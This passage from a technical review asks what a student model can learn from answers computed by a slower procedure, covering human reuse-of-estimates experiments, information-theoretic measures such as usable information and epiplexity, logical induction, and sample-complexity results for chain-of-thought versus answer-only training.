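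In the first experiment, with 84 participants, Dasgupta reports that the first estimate averaged 59 per cent after typical examples, 50 per cent with no examples and 31 per cent after odd ones. The distortion carried over to the second question. People who had read the odd examples, such as cows and canoes, put the probability of C or R at 46 per cent, against 57 per cent for those who had read no list. Typical examples had a weaker effect on the second answer, which one analysis detected and another did not. This carried-over error is the danger mentioned earlier for a teacher that uses its student's answers.

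*Amortized Hypothesis Generation* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2017) had set out two possibilities for what people keep from the first question. They might keep the individual examples that came to mind and count them again, which would be like storing part of the trace. Or they might keep only the final estimate for C and add a new one for R, which would be like storing the slow answer. If distracted people think of fewer examples, the two possibilities predict different effects of distraction. If people reuse examples, distraction during the second question should strengthen the carry-over, because there are fewer new examples to dilute the old ones. If they reuse the estimate, distraction during the first question should matter more, because it makes that estimate more biased.

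In the second experiment, 80 people had to remember three digits during either the first or the second question. Some follow-up questions did not contain the first, such as T or R after C. The answers to the two questions correlated more strongly when the questions overlapped (0.41) than when they did not (0.15), so people were not just repeating a high or low number. Dasgupta and colleagues concluded that people store the summary. Odd examples lowered the second answer by 6.9 points when people were distracted during the first question, and by 3.2 points, which was not significant, when they were distracted during the second. But the difference between these effects is only slightly larger than its margin of error, about 3.1 points on a rough calculation, and for typical examples the two effects were almost equal (5.8 and 5.3). The experiment therefore provides good evidence of reuse but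 only thin evidence that people discard the working and keep the answer.

A third experiment, with 100 people, changed the visible object between questions. After a question about a photograph with a rug, the next photograph contained either a curtain, which tends to appear among the same things, or a car, which does not. Typical examples in the first question affected the second answer when the objects were similar but not when they were dissimilar, though the difference between the two cases was again not significant (p = 0.07). Odd examples had no detectable effect on the second answer in either case. If the pattern is real, people have some sense of when an old answer applies. A network has no separate way to handle unfamiliar queries, because it uses the same weights for every query.

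Compared with alphabet arithmetic, these studies suggest that people do something between storing answers and learning a procedure. People seem to remember results and reuse them in new calculations, which helps them with a new query only if it contains an old one.

### Slow judgments as training labels

In these experiments the person was both teacher and student, but Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to transfer slow human judgments to a machine in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. The obstacle they saw was C_train. If it takes five hours to check the facts in a lecture, a million such labels would take five million hours, or about 2,500 working years. They therefore proposed to collect a few slow judgments and many quick ones, and to use the quick ones as clues to what people would say after longer thought. Ought, the research organization that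 ran the project with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presented it on its page *Predicting Slow Judgments* as practice for distillation, with human judgment as the teacher.

The participants answered two kinds of question by giving a probability. Some called for rough estimation, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. Others asked whether a politician's statement was true, which participants could research on the web. On the estimation questions, they gave a first answer within 15 seconds, could revise it during the next 60, and had another 180 for their slow answer. For the political statements, the corresponding periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The project collected 18,577 judgments, a third of them slow, on 2,379 estimation questions, and 7,974 judgments on 1,769 political statements.

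Evans and colleagues reported that the dataset was not good enough for its purpose. Slow judgments were more accurate than quick ones, but by less than the researchers had expected. Differences between participants were hard to distinguish from noise, so an algorithm could not predict one person's answer from the answers of similar people. The questions differed in ways that affected the answers, but the algorithms of the time could make little use of these differences.

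Because this attempt failed to produce a test, it gives almost no evidence about whether a network can learn a procedure of careful human thought. It does qualify two of the candidate differences. First, slow answers from people are noisy, even though those from a computer program may not be. Two people who think for four minutes about the whale can disagree. Second, a slow label may contain little that a quick one lacks. Where four minutes of thought hardly improve on 15 seconds, a student trained on the quick labels would do nearly as well as one trained on the slow ones.

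## Theory: can an answer computed from the query contain anything new?

Evans and colleagues had to measure how much extra thought added to people's answers. An exact procedure such as long multiplication needs no experiment, because a standard argument from information theory shows that the computed answer adds no information to the query. Yet networks do learn from such answers, so either the argument is flawed or information in this sense differs from what a network learns.

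### The argument that it adds nothing

Entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, is the average of log₂ 1/P(y) over the possible values y of an unknown quantity Y. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a multiplication query drawn at random from them has an entropy of log₂ 8,100, or about 13 bits. For anyone who knows the query X and the procedure R, only one answer is possible, so H(R(X) | X) = 0.

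More elaborate processing doesn't help. Let W be whatever a trainer wants to learn about, X the data collected, and Y anything computed from X. The mutual information I(X; W) = H(W) − H(W | X) is the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about W. The data-processing inequality is

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W).

So no calculation on the data, with or without random steps, can leave someone better informed about W than the data already did.

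A counterpart holds for single files and needs no probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. For any computable function f,

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where c is a fixed constant, because one can print f(x) by running the program for x and passing the result to the program for f. A file of a million random two-digit multiplication queries takes about 13 million bits to store. If someone deletes the column of products, a few lines of code restore it.

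A student that starts without R can learn R from the labels. But the same inequality limits the information it can gain to the length of a program for R, which is tiny for multiplication. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this fits AlphaZero badly, because its rules and learning algorithm are simple to describe but its trained weights take up megabytes.

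### The scandal of deduction

Philosophers have had the same problem with logic. On a standard account, the information in a statement is the set of possibilities it rules out, and its amount is −log₂ of the statement's probability. When a conclusion follows from premises, the premises already rule out everything the conclusion rules out, so deduction never adds information. Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction", after C. D. Broad's remark that the unsolved problems of induction were a scandal of philosophy.

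*The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008) reviews attempts to remove the scandal. Carl Hempel accepted the result and held that a theorem may be psychologically new but is never objectively new. Michael Dummett thought this absurd, since anyone who accepted the axioms of a mathematical theory would then know all its theorems. Wittgenstein blamed the notation and held that, in a suitable one, a reader could see by inspection that the conclusion follows. For statements built from "and", "or", "not" and "if", a truth table is such a notation, because it lists every combination of true and false. But with 50 basic statements, the table has 2⁵⁰ rows, about a million billion.

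Hintikka's own solution was to define two kinds of information. Hintikka explains in *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics* that a statement does not always reveal which possibilities it excludes, so some that look open are already excluded. Surface information counts these as open until someone rules them out by reasoning, so deduction can increase it. Depth information leaves them out from the start. In the factoring example, 4183 looks as if it could be prime until someone finds that it is 47 × 89.

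D'Agostino and Floridi object that Hintikka's measure grows only in arguments that bring new individuals into the reasoning. Under this measure, everything a truth table can check is uninformative, because a mechanical procedure for checking it exists. They reply that a procedure is no help if nobody has time to finish it. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that a fast general test for the logical truths that truth tables can check would give fast solutions to a large class of hard problems, and most computer scientists think no such test exists.

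D'Agostino and Floridi therefore rank inferences by how much temporary supposition they need. From "P or Q", "if P then S" and "if Q then S", one can conclude S by supposing P and then Q and reaching S each time, though the premises assert neither P nor Q on its own. Inferences that need no suppositions are quick to check, and checking takes more work as suppositions nest inside one another. D'Agostino and Larese (2023) describe an extension of this approach to first-order logic, which Hintikka had in mind. A conclusion can then be new to a reasoner who can handle only shallower inferences, even though the premises imply it.

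Probability theory has a version of this problem, called logical omniscience. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. The laws of probability then require a reasoner to be at least as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if the reasoner hasn't calculated the digit yet.

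### Usable information

In all of these cases the trouble comes from an observer who can compute anything at no cost. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace that observer with one who has a limited set 𝒱 of prediction rules. Each rule f turns a query x into a probability for every possible label, written f[x](y). The uncertainty that remains for this observer is the average surprise under the best available rule:

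H_𝒱(Y | X) = the minimum, over f in 𝒱, of the average of −log₂ f[x](y).

Without the query, the observer can only give the same probabilities every time, and the corresponding minimum is H_𝒱(Y). Usable information is the difference:

I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y | X).

If 𝒱 contains every possible rule, these quantities reduce to Shannon's.

Suppose the label is whether the product of two random whole numbers is odd or even. The product is even three times out of four, so the label's entropy is 0.81 bits. An observer who can read both numbers has no uncertainty about the label. If the observer can use only one number, an even number guarantees an even product, but an odd number leaves both outcomes equally likely. Half a bit of uncertainty therefore remains on average, and the usable information is 0.31 bits. If somebody multiplies the numbers first and gives this observer the product, all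 0.81 bits become usable, so multiplying has created half a bit of usable information.

Xu and colleagues use encryption as an example. A reader with unlimited computing could break the code, so an encrypted message has the same Shannon information as its plain text about anything the reader might want to predict. A reader with limited computing learns almost nothing from the encrypted version. They conclude that computation can create usable information, violating the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets, uses the same measure but rejects this description on the grounds that processing only makes existing information easier to use. The two papers agree on the mathematics. The inequality still holds for Shannon information, but a student that must answer in one forward pass can use only part of that information.

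When the slow answer is the label, H_𝒱(R(X) | X) can be well above zero, which removes the paradox. But it is an odd measure of what a label teaches, because it measures the surprise that remains under the best rule in 𝒱. Training can never remove that surprise, so the quantity shows how much the student will fail to learn. Finzi and colleagues make this objection and add that 𝒱 limits the time it takes to apply a rule but not the time it takes to find one.

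### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues' alternative is epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, which separates what a limited observer can learn from what will go on looking random. Imagine sending someone a dataset in as few bits as possible. The sender first transmits a program P that gives probabilities for the data, then the details that the program does not predict, which take log₂ 1/P(X) bits. Only programs that finish within a time limit T are allowed. Let P\* be the one with the smallest average total,

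|P| + average of log₂ 1/P(X),

where |P| is the program's length in bits. Its two parts are the epiplexity, S_T(X) = |P\*|, and the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = the average of log₂ 1/P\*(X). For labels, the program receives the query as well, which gives S_T(Y | X) and H_T(Y | X).

A run of coin tosses has low epiplexity because the best program is very short ("every outcome is equally likely") and the tosses themselves take up the rest of the message. The alternating sequence 010101… also has low epiplexity, since a short program predicts all of it. Epiplexity is high only when a longer program removes more bits from the second part of the message than it adds to the first. The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, which kothasuhas wrote about the paper, applies this to the theorems that the proof-checking language Lean accepts. With unlimited time, a short program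 could list every string of symbols and check each one. A longer program would probably do better when time is limited, by building in the most repeatable structures in mathematics so that it doesn't have to work them out each time.

Finzi and colleagues' first theorem concerns pseudorandom generators. These are fast programs G that stretch a random seed of k bits into a much longer string of n bits, which no fast test can distinguish from true randomness except by a tiny margin ε. Nobody has proved that they exist, although modern cryptography relies on them. A generator might turn 256 bits into a million. The Shannon entropy of the output is then at most 256 bits, because the seed determines everything. For an observer limited to polynomial time, the usual definition of a feasible computation, the theorem gives

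time-bounded entropy > n − 2 − nε, and epiplexity ≤ c + nε.

The observer therefore faces almost a million bits of apparent randomness and practically no structure.

The proof turns a good predictor into a test. Suppose a fast program P could encode the generator's output in noticeably fewer than n bits. For a given t, the test checks whether P gives a string a probability of at least 2^−(n−t), which would save at least t bits. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2^(n−t) of the 2ⁿ possible strings can pass, and a truly random string passes with probability at most 2^−t. The generator's output can pass with probability at most ε higher, or the test would distinguish it from a random string. Adding these probabilities for every t from 1 to n limits the average saving to 1 + nε bits. A trivial program can encode any string in about n bits, so a longer fast program can gain almost nothing.

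A deterministic calculation can thus create a great deal of information for a limited observer without creating anything to learn. The theorem does not quite describe training on slow answers, because its observer never sees the seed, whereas a student sees the query. With the seed and enough time to run G, the observer could predict every bit. A slow answer looks random to the student only when R needs more computing than the student has. Finzi and colleagues think smaller gaps in computing probably matter too, including the one between a fixed-depth network and a chain of thought, but their proofs do not cover them.

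There is also little theory on when a calculation creates learnable structure. Under a similar assumption, Finzi and colleagues proved that the epiplexity of some data grows with the logarithm of the data's length. That is far less than networks seem to extract from real data. The evidence for larger amounts of epiplexity comes from experiments.

### Three rules for a row of cells

In the most relevant of these experiments, by Finzi and colleagues, the data consisted entirely of queries and computed answers. The query was a row of 64 cells, each holding 0 or 1, and the answer was the same row after 48 steps of an elementary cellular automaton. At each step, a fixed rule updates all the cells at once, computing each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

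They tried three rules. To prepare the queries, they ran each rule for 1,000 steps from a random start, which removed the untypical early behaviour. Then they trained transformers (the type of network behind language models) with one to nine layers to predict the answer directly. They estimated epiplexity and entropy for a dataset of 100 million answer tokens.

The measurement used distillation, in which a teacher network trained on the real pairs and a student network learned from labels the teacher generated. At each step, the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's predictions is roughly the number of bits needed to send the student the teacher's next label. The sum over all steps estimates the length of a program for the trained student. A cruder estimate is the area between the training-loss curve and its final level. This area is small if the loss never falls or falls immediately.

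| Rule | New value of a cell | Course of training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | the opposite of its left neighbour | fast, to the best possible predictions | low | low |
| 30 | its left neighbour, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | no progress | maximal | almost none |
| 54 | its old value, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | slow but continuing | medium | high |

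Rule 15 is easy for a network because each step only moves every value one place to the right and flips it. After 48 steps the flips cancel out, so the answer is the original row moved 48 places, and a network can replace all the steps with one act of copying. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide, and a network can keep improving by learning more of them. The networks found no similar shortcut or patterns they could use for rule 30.

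All three procedures perform 3,072 updates per answer (48 rounds of 64), so the amount of computation behind a label doesn't indicate how much a student can learn from it. This also affects the break-even calculation given earlier. Slow answers take the same computation under all three rules, but training a student on rule 30 never breaks even, however many queries there are, because the student never produces useful answers.

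Networks of the sizes Finzi and colleagues tried failed to learn rule 30 over 48 steps, but that failure depends on the number of steps and the network as well as the rule. In a separate test with only eight steps, transformers predicted the later row from the earlier one as well as possible, and the researchers wrote out a program of the kind a transformer can run to show how. Predicting the earlier row from the later one was harder, and a gap persisted.

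Another experiment suggests that the trace affects what a network learns, not only how easily it learns. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 54 for 64 steps and compared networks that predicted the last row directly with networks that first wrote out intermediate rows. With little compute, the direct networks did better. Above a certain amount, the networks that wrote out every fourth row suddenly overtook them, and the epiplexity of these networks fell sharply. Writing out fewer rows gave no advantage. The networks that wrote out every fourth row had probably learned the rule itself, which is short, and applied it repeatedly. The direct networks could not carry out that many steps, so they probably had to learn facts about patterns and collisions, which take a longer program to state. This explanation is inferred from the measurements, since the experiment did not examine the networks' internal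 computations.

On this reading, a student trained only on answers may learn more than R contains, in the sense that its program is longer. Finzi and colleagues used records of chess games to test whether the extra structure is useful on other tasks. One set of models learned to predict the moves followed by the final board, which is a simple calculation from the moves. Another set received the board first and had to predict the moves that led to it. The second order was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples of each new task, the two sets of models solved chess puzzles about equally well, but those that had received the board first were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular task.

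### A learner that runs ahead of its teacher

None of this explains how a reasoner should assign probabilities to answers it could work out but hasn't. Garrabrant and colleagues built a learner for this situation. Each day, a slow theorem prover publishes new theorems and the learner revises the probability it assigns to every sentence of a formal language. In this report's terms, the prover is the teacher, its theorems are the slow answers, and the learner has to predict later theorems from those it has already received.

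The logical induction criterion is a standard for good predictions that treats a learner's probabilities as market prices. The probability of a sentence is the price of a share that pays \$1 if the sentence is true, and traders may buy and sell at that price. If the learner priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader could buy one share a day and, once the proof had appeared, gain 50 cents on each, with no limit on the total. The criterion requires that no trading strategy computable in polynomial time have unlimited possible gains while its possible losses stay limited. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable learner can meet it.

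One consequence, which they call provability induction, is that the learner overtakes the prover. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be theorems that a program can write down quickly, however long their proofs may be, and let ℙₙ(φₙ) be the probability that the learner gives the nth theorem on day n. Then

ℙₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n grows.

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but needs f(n) days to run on input n, and no general proof of this pattern exists. The prover has to run the program in full for each n. For large enough n, the learner is nearly certain by day n that the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2, which is f(n) − n days before the prover finishes. Otherwise the price of these theorems would keep falling below 1 − ε for some ε > 0 and, as before, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and collect a profit of at least ε.

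The learner settles on the right frequency when the answers have no pattern that a fast program can find. For example, it gives a probability of about 10 per cent to a 7 at a very distant position of π, provided that the digits there are hard to predict. Similarly, the transformers did no better on Rule 30 than predicting the overall odds.

Logical induction shows that a learner can consistently gain from facts that already follow from what it has accepted. This result is not a guide to practice, because the guarantee holds only in the limit, with no useful bound on how many days must pass first. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical".

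### Do ordinary labels differ?

Limits on computing explain why a student can learn from slow answers, but the explanation applies equally to other labels. An annotator's label "cat" also depends on the picture in a way that the student can't yet compute. Finzi and colleagues suggest that if a large enough computer could simulate the processes behind natural data, computed data could in principle replace all of it. Real learners can't run such a simulation, so they have to find the structure in the results, as they do with rule 54. Finzi and colleagues' measure worked the same way on natural data. Web text had the most epiplexity, followed by records of chess games and then small images, in which over 99 per cent of the information looked random.

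*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) argues similarly that market prices may come from a partly deterministic mechanism, but an investor with limited computing still has to discover it. The paper adds that if a learner receives the code of the simulator that produced its data, the epiplexity of the data given that code can collapse. But a student that receives the code for rule 30 still can't run 48 steps in a pass that is too short for them. For the student, knowing R is different from being able to run it, contrary to the argument at the start of this section. So the fact that a trainer has the code for R, while nobody has the code for an annotator, isn't enough to separate slow answers from photos.

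Having R gives the trainer more control over which answers to generate. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) trains a data generator with a reward for raising the learner's estimated epiplexity, which should steer the generator away from material like rule 30. A trainer with a slow procedure could use the same signal to choose queries. But the paper also uses the signal to select from existing data, so the method does not require a procedure that can label any query.

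One difference remains between the two kinds of label. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish logical uncertainty, which reasoning can remove, from empirical uncertainty, such as how an unseen coin landed, which it can't. All of a student's errors on rule 30 come from logical uncertainty, and a system with time for 48 steps would make none of them. Some errors in predicting survival from a scan would remain with any amount of computing. For a student of fixed size, both kinds of label can produce the same flat loss curve, so the difference doesn't affect what that student learns. It does matter when deciding whether to give the system a longer calculation or to collect more information about the patient.

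## Theory: how hard is it to learn from answers alone?

Usable information and epiplexity describe how much a student with limited computing can learn from slow answers. A trainer also wants to know how many answers the student needs before it can predict the rest, and how much computing it takes to find the rule behind them. Since 2025, learning theorists have worked out much of this for a simple model of written reasoning, both when the student sees the reasoning trace and when it sees only the answers.

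### One rule applied many times

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) treats a slow procedure as a single small rule applied many times. The rule f reads a string of tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes) and outputs one more token. The procedure appends this token to the string and applies f to the longer string, repeating until it has added T tokens. These T tokens are the trace, and the last one is the slow answer. For example, suppose f outputs 1 if the last two tokens differ and 0 if they are the same. From the query 01, four steps produce the trace 1, 0, 1, 1, so the answer is 1.

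The learner knows a class of possible rules but not which of them produced the data. Each training example pairs a query with either the last token (answer-only training) or all T tokens (trace training). In both cases, the learner is tested on predicting the last token for a new query from the same distribution. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the usual theory of learning from examples, the learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training examples, its error on new queries is at most ε. The sample complexity is the number of examples m needed to succeed for the worst rule in the class and the worst distribution of queries.

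Within this model, answer-only training is ordinary supervised learning by definition. Running a rule f for T steps gives a single function from queries to answers, and the learner has to learn that function from labelled examples. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) describes trace training as "not formally a standard PAC classification problem", because the training examples contain side information that is missing at test time.

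The deflationary reply discussed earlier was that a trace is just a longer label. Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, gives a precise version of it. If the test also requires the whole trace, the task is ordinary multiclass learning, with every possible trace as a class. The reply doesn't cover a student who is trained on traces but tested only on answers. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, build their theory around this mismatch.

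### How many answers are enough

If the class contains N rules, there are at most N functions from queries to answers, however large T is. Joshi and colleagues conclude that

m ≤ (2/ε)(ln N + ln(1/δ))

examples are enough, with or without traces. Take all programs of up to 1,000 bits. An error of 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence requires about 140,000 examples, whether the programs run for ten steps or ten billion.

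Exact labels reduce the number of examples needed. The earlier guarantee for supervised learning allows for labels that no rule in the class fits perfectly. With a million rules and a margin of 1 per cent, it requires about 92,000 examples, while the formula above requires about 3,700 at the same confidence. The smaller number is enough whenever some rule in the class fits every label. Slow answers meet this condition if the class includes R, but so would cat photos labelled without mistakes.

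Many classes are infinite, and for these theorists replace ln N with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of queries if, for every combination of yes and no answers to them, some rule in the class gives exactly those answers. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. For example, the rules "answer yes if the number is at least c" have VC dimension 1. They can give either answer to any one number, but no choice of c gives yes for 3 and no for 5. With VC dimension d, the sample complexity is (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, up to a constant factor. A high d makes learning slow because the answers to some queries in a shattered set give no information about the answers to the others.

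Joshi and colleagues showed that if f has VC dimension d, the T-step function has VC dimension at most about dT, and that some classes reach this limit. In those classes, a learner with fewer than dT/2 answers has an error of at least 25 per cent with probability 0.8 or more.

Hanneke and colleagues give a simple example. Each rule contains a hidden infinite string of bits. If the tokens so far match the beginning of the hidden string, f outputs its next bit, and otherwise it outputs 0. This class has VC dimension 1. Now take the T queries 0, 00, 000 and so on, up to a row of T zeros, and suppose that the hidden string begins with T zeros. Starting from j zeros, T steps lead to position j + T of the hidden string. The T answers are therefore T different bits, which can be anything, so the VC dimension of the T-step function is at least T. (It is exactly T.)

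Suppose T is 1,000, the hidden bits after the zeros came from coin tosses, and the learner is given the answers to 100 of these queries, drawn at random with repeats. It gets about 95 different answers and has to guess the rest, so it is wrong about 45 per cent of the time. The trace for each query also contains the answers to all the shorter ones, so a learner trained on traces has to guess only when a new query is longer than any in its training data. That happens about 1 per cent of the time, and half of those guesses are right.

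Hanneke and colleagues produced almost any growth rate between constant and linear by limiting where the hidden string can contain a 1. If the 1s can occur only at positions 1, 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on (or at the same positions shifted along), any stretch of T positions can contain at most about √T of them, and the VC dimension grows as √T. They also proved that no single measure of a class of the kind learning theorists use can both identify which classes grow more slowly than T and give a bound for each. So the number of answers a student needs depends on the rule as well as the length of the calculation, as it did with the cellular automata.

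With traces, the dependence on T disappears for every class of finite VC dimension. Joshi and colleagues had reduced the dependence to a factor of log T by treating a trace of T tokens as T ordinary examples of f. Hanneke and colleagues removed that factor in April 2026, although their bound contains another factor that can be exponentially larger than d. In July, Li proved that learning to reproduce whole traces takes no more examples than learning a single step, up to a constant, even though one wrong token makes the whole trace wrong.

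Li's method is far too slow to use. In November, *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) reached the same rate for binary tokens with a simple method, which fits several rules to random resamples of the training traces and lets them vote on each token. Voting helps because different rules make mistakes at different steps. For 1,000 steps and 99 per cent confidence, 18 rules are enough. A single rule that fits all the training traces can require about log T times as many examples.

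How much a reasoning trace helps depends on the problem. Altabaa and colleagues measured this in 2025 by how often a wrong rule would go undetected. If a rule gives wrong answers on 1 per cent of queries, it takes 100 examples on average to detect the error from answers alone. If the rule's trace is wrong on half of all queries, it takes only two examples with traces on average. But if the trace is wrong only when the answer is, seeing the trace doesn't help.

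In *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) counted the mistakes of a learner that must answer each query before seeing the correct answer, while an adversary chooses the queries. For classes in which the number of mistakes on single steps is finite, the number of mistakes with answer-only training grows at most with log T, and training on traces again removes the growth. In one natural class, the linear thresholds, f gives a weight to each of the last d tokens, adds up the weights of the 1s, and outputs 1 if the total is high enough. For this class, however, the learner makes about d² mistakes with or without the trace, and the two counts differ by at most a constant factor.

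### Enough information, too much computing

With linear thresholds, a learner can have all the answers it needs and still be unable to use them. There are only roughly 2^(d²) such rules on d bits, so by the formula for finite classes, a number of answers proportional to d² is enough for any T. If the learner has traces, every token gives an inequality on the weights, and linear programming finds weights that satisfy them all in polynomial time. With answers alone, the learner sees only the final 0 or 1 after T hidden steps.

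Joshi and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these rules from answers alone, even one allowed to output another kind of predictor. The proof assumes that circuits with a fixed number of layers of threshold gates are hard to learn, which follows from standard assumptions in cryptography, such as the difficulty of inverting RSA encryption. With the right weights, a linear threshold applied repeatedly can compute the same function as any such circuit, so an algorithm that learned the thresholds quickly would also learn the circuits quickly. Joshi and colleagues think this computational gap between learning from answers and learning from traces may be the biggest advantage of traces.

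The difficulty is even clearer for the class of all short programs, where the 140,000 examples would be enough to identify a good program, but the learner would have to search through about 2^1,000 candidates to find it. Joshi and colleagues constructed a class of next-token rules that can imitate any Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. When the learner sees traces from this class, the number of examples it needs depends mainly on the program's length, and the training time is polynomial in the program's running time.

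In these results, training on traces makes the rule much easier to find, but it does not reduce the number of steps needed to answer a query. The trained student still applies its learned rule T times to each new query, as the teacher did.

### A secret set of bits

Parity is the standard example in this part of learning theory, and it helps tell several of the candidate differences apart. The query is a string of n bits. A secret subset of the positions determines the answer, which is 1 if the number of 1s in those positions is odd and 0 if it is even. The slow procedure goes through the secret positions one by one and keeps a running parity.

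With exact answers, each example is a linear equation. Let sᵢ be 1 if position i is in the secret set and 0 if not, and let all sums be modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose the queries 110, 011 and 111 have the answers 1, 1 and 0. Then s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1 and s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0. Adding the first and last equations gives s₃ = 1, so s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1. This method is Gaussian elimination, which is taught at school for solving simultaneous equations.

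Slightly more than n random answers are enough to identify the right subset. Any wrong subset gives the right answer on exactly half of all queries, so it matches m random examples with probability 2⁻ᵐ. There are fewer than 2ⁿ wrong subsets, so the chance that any of them matches n + 10 examples is less than one in a thousand. Elimination on m equations in n unknowns takes time proportional to mn² (*Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications*, 2026), or about a million elementary steps for 110 equations in 100 unknowns.

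Now suppose each answer is wrong with some probability p below one half. *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) gives the standard definition of this problem. If p is 10 per cent, about twice as many answers contain enough information to identify the subset, but elimination no longer works, because it adds equations together and their errors build up. The sum of 50 equations is right with probability (1 + 0.8⁵⁰)/2, which is almost exactly one half. Theorists believe that no polynomial-time method can find the subset, and *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) assumes this in a hardness proof.

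For a learner that can do elimination, exact answers make a problem that looks intractable easy. This is by far the best case for the view that the lack of noise makes slow answers different. But neural networks don't normally learn by elimination. Gradient descent averages over many examples, so it resembles a statistical query learner, which can get only averages over the whole distribution, each with a small error. One such average is how often bit 7 agrees with the answer. If the secret set has more than one position, they agree half the time, whichever positions are in it. Any two different parities are completely uncorrelated on random queries, so almost every average looks the same for every secret set. A statistical query learner therefore fails with or without noise in the answers.

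Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved a version of this for gradient training on exact answers. When the secret set contains a fixed share of the positions, a method that uses polynomially many approximate gradients does hardly better than guessing. The theorem lets an adversary choose the error in each gradient, but an exponentially small error is enough to hide the signal. The theorem does not rule out stochastic gradient descent, which Kim and Suzuki point out can in principle train a network to learn parity by using individual examples to imitate an algorithm like elimination.

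A trace that lists the running parity after each position makes parity easy for either kind of learner. Where the query has a 1, the running parity changes if and only if that position is in the secret set. A learner can therefore work out the secret set once every position has contained a 1 in some query. For 100 bits, 14 random traces are enough with 99 per cent confidence, compared with a little over 100 answers. The saving depends on the queries, because if each query contained a single 1, its trace would reveal nothing more than its answer.

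Kim and Suzuki used a slightly different trace, which gives the parities of pairs of secret bits, then of pairs of those pairs, and so on up to the answer. A one-layer transformer trained on this trace, with the correct earlier values supplied at each step, learned the task in a single gradient update. Each step involves only two bits, and there are only 4,950 ways to choose a pair from 100 bits, so the right pair can be identified from averages over the training data. The full problem has 2^100 possible subsets. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) similarly derives a favourable learning bound for the parity of all the bits in a string when the network writes out intermediate steps, and a much worse one when it doesn't.

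### Asking for labels

The hardness assumption for noisy parity applies to learners that cannot choose their queries. Choosing them makes the task easier. If the answers are exact, the learner can query the n strings that contain a single 1, and each answer shows whether that position is in the secret set. If 10 per cent of answers are wrong, it can take a random string, flip bit i and compare the answers for the two strings. Without noise, the answers would differ only if position i is in the set. Noise reverses the result of this comparison 18 per cent of the time. For 100 positions, a majority vote over 51 such pairs per position almost certainly recovers the whole set, using about 10,000 queries.

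The classic result on learning from queries concerns finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states that read a string one symbol at a time and then accept or reject it. In *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987), Dana Angluin gave a method for learning any such machine in polynomial time. The learner can ask whether the machine accepts a particular string. It can also propose a complete machine and, if the proposal is wrong, receive a string that the two machines classify differently.

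Angluin's learner keeps a table of whether the machine accepts each combination of a beginning and an ending. If some ending makes the machine accept after one beginning but reject after another, the two beginnings must have led to different states. For example, the machine that accepts strings with an odd number of 1s rejects the empty string and accepts 1, so it has at least two states. Adding any ending to 11 gives the same result as adding it to the empty string, so 11 doesn't require a third state. When the table is complete, the learner proposes a machine, and every counterexample reveals at least one state the learner had missed.

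If the learner cannot choose the strings, the same task is probably intractable. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that learning automata from random examples is as hard as breaking standard cryptography. Labels on request can therefore make an infeasible problem feasible, whereas the earlier comparison with a patient annotator suggested only a difference of degree.

A slow procedure is also better than a person at answering a learner's queries, because it can run on any string the learner constructs, just as long multiplication works on any pair of numbers. In 1992, Eric Baum and Kenneth Lang tried using human annotators to answer queries from a network that was learning to recognize handwritten characters. Many of the images the network constructed were blends of characters that nobody could recognize, so they had no correct label. With a slow procedure, a trainer can also replace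 Angluin's second kind of question by comparing the proposed machine with R on random strings.

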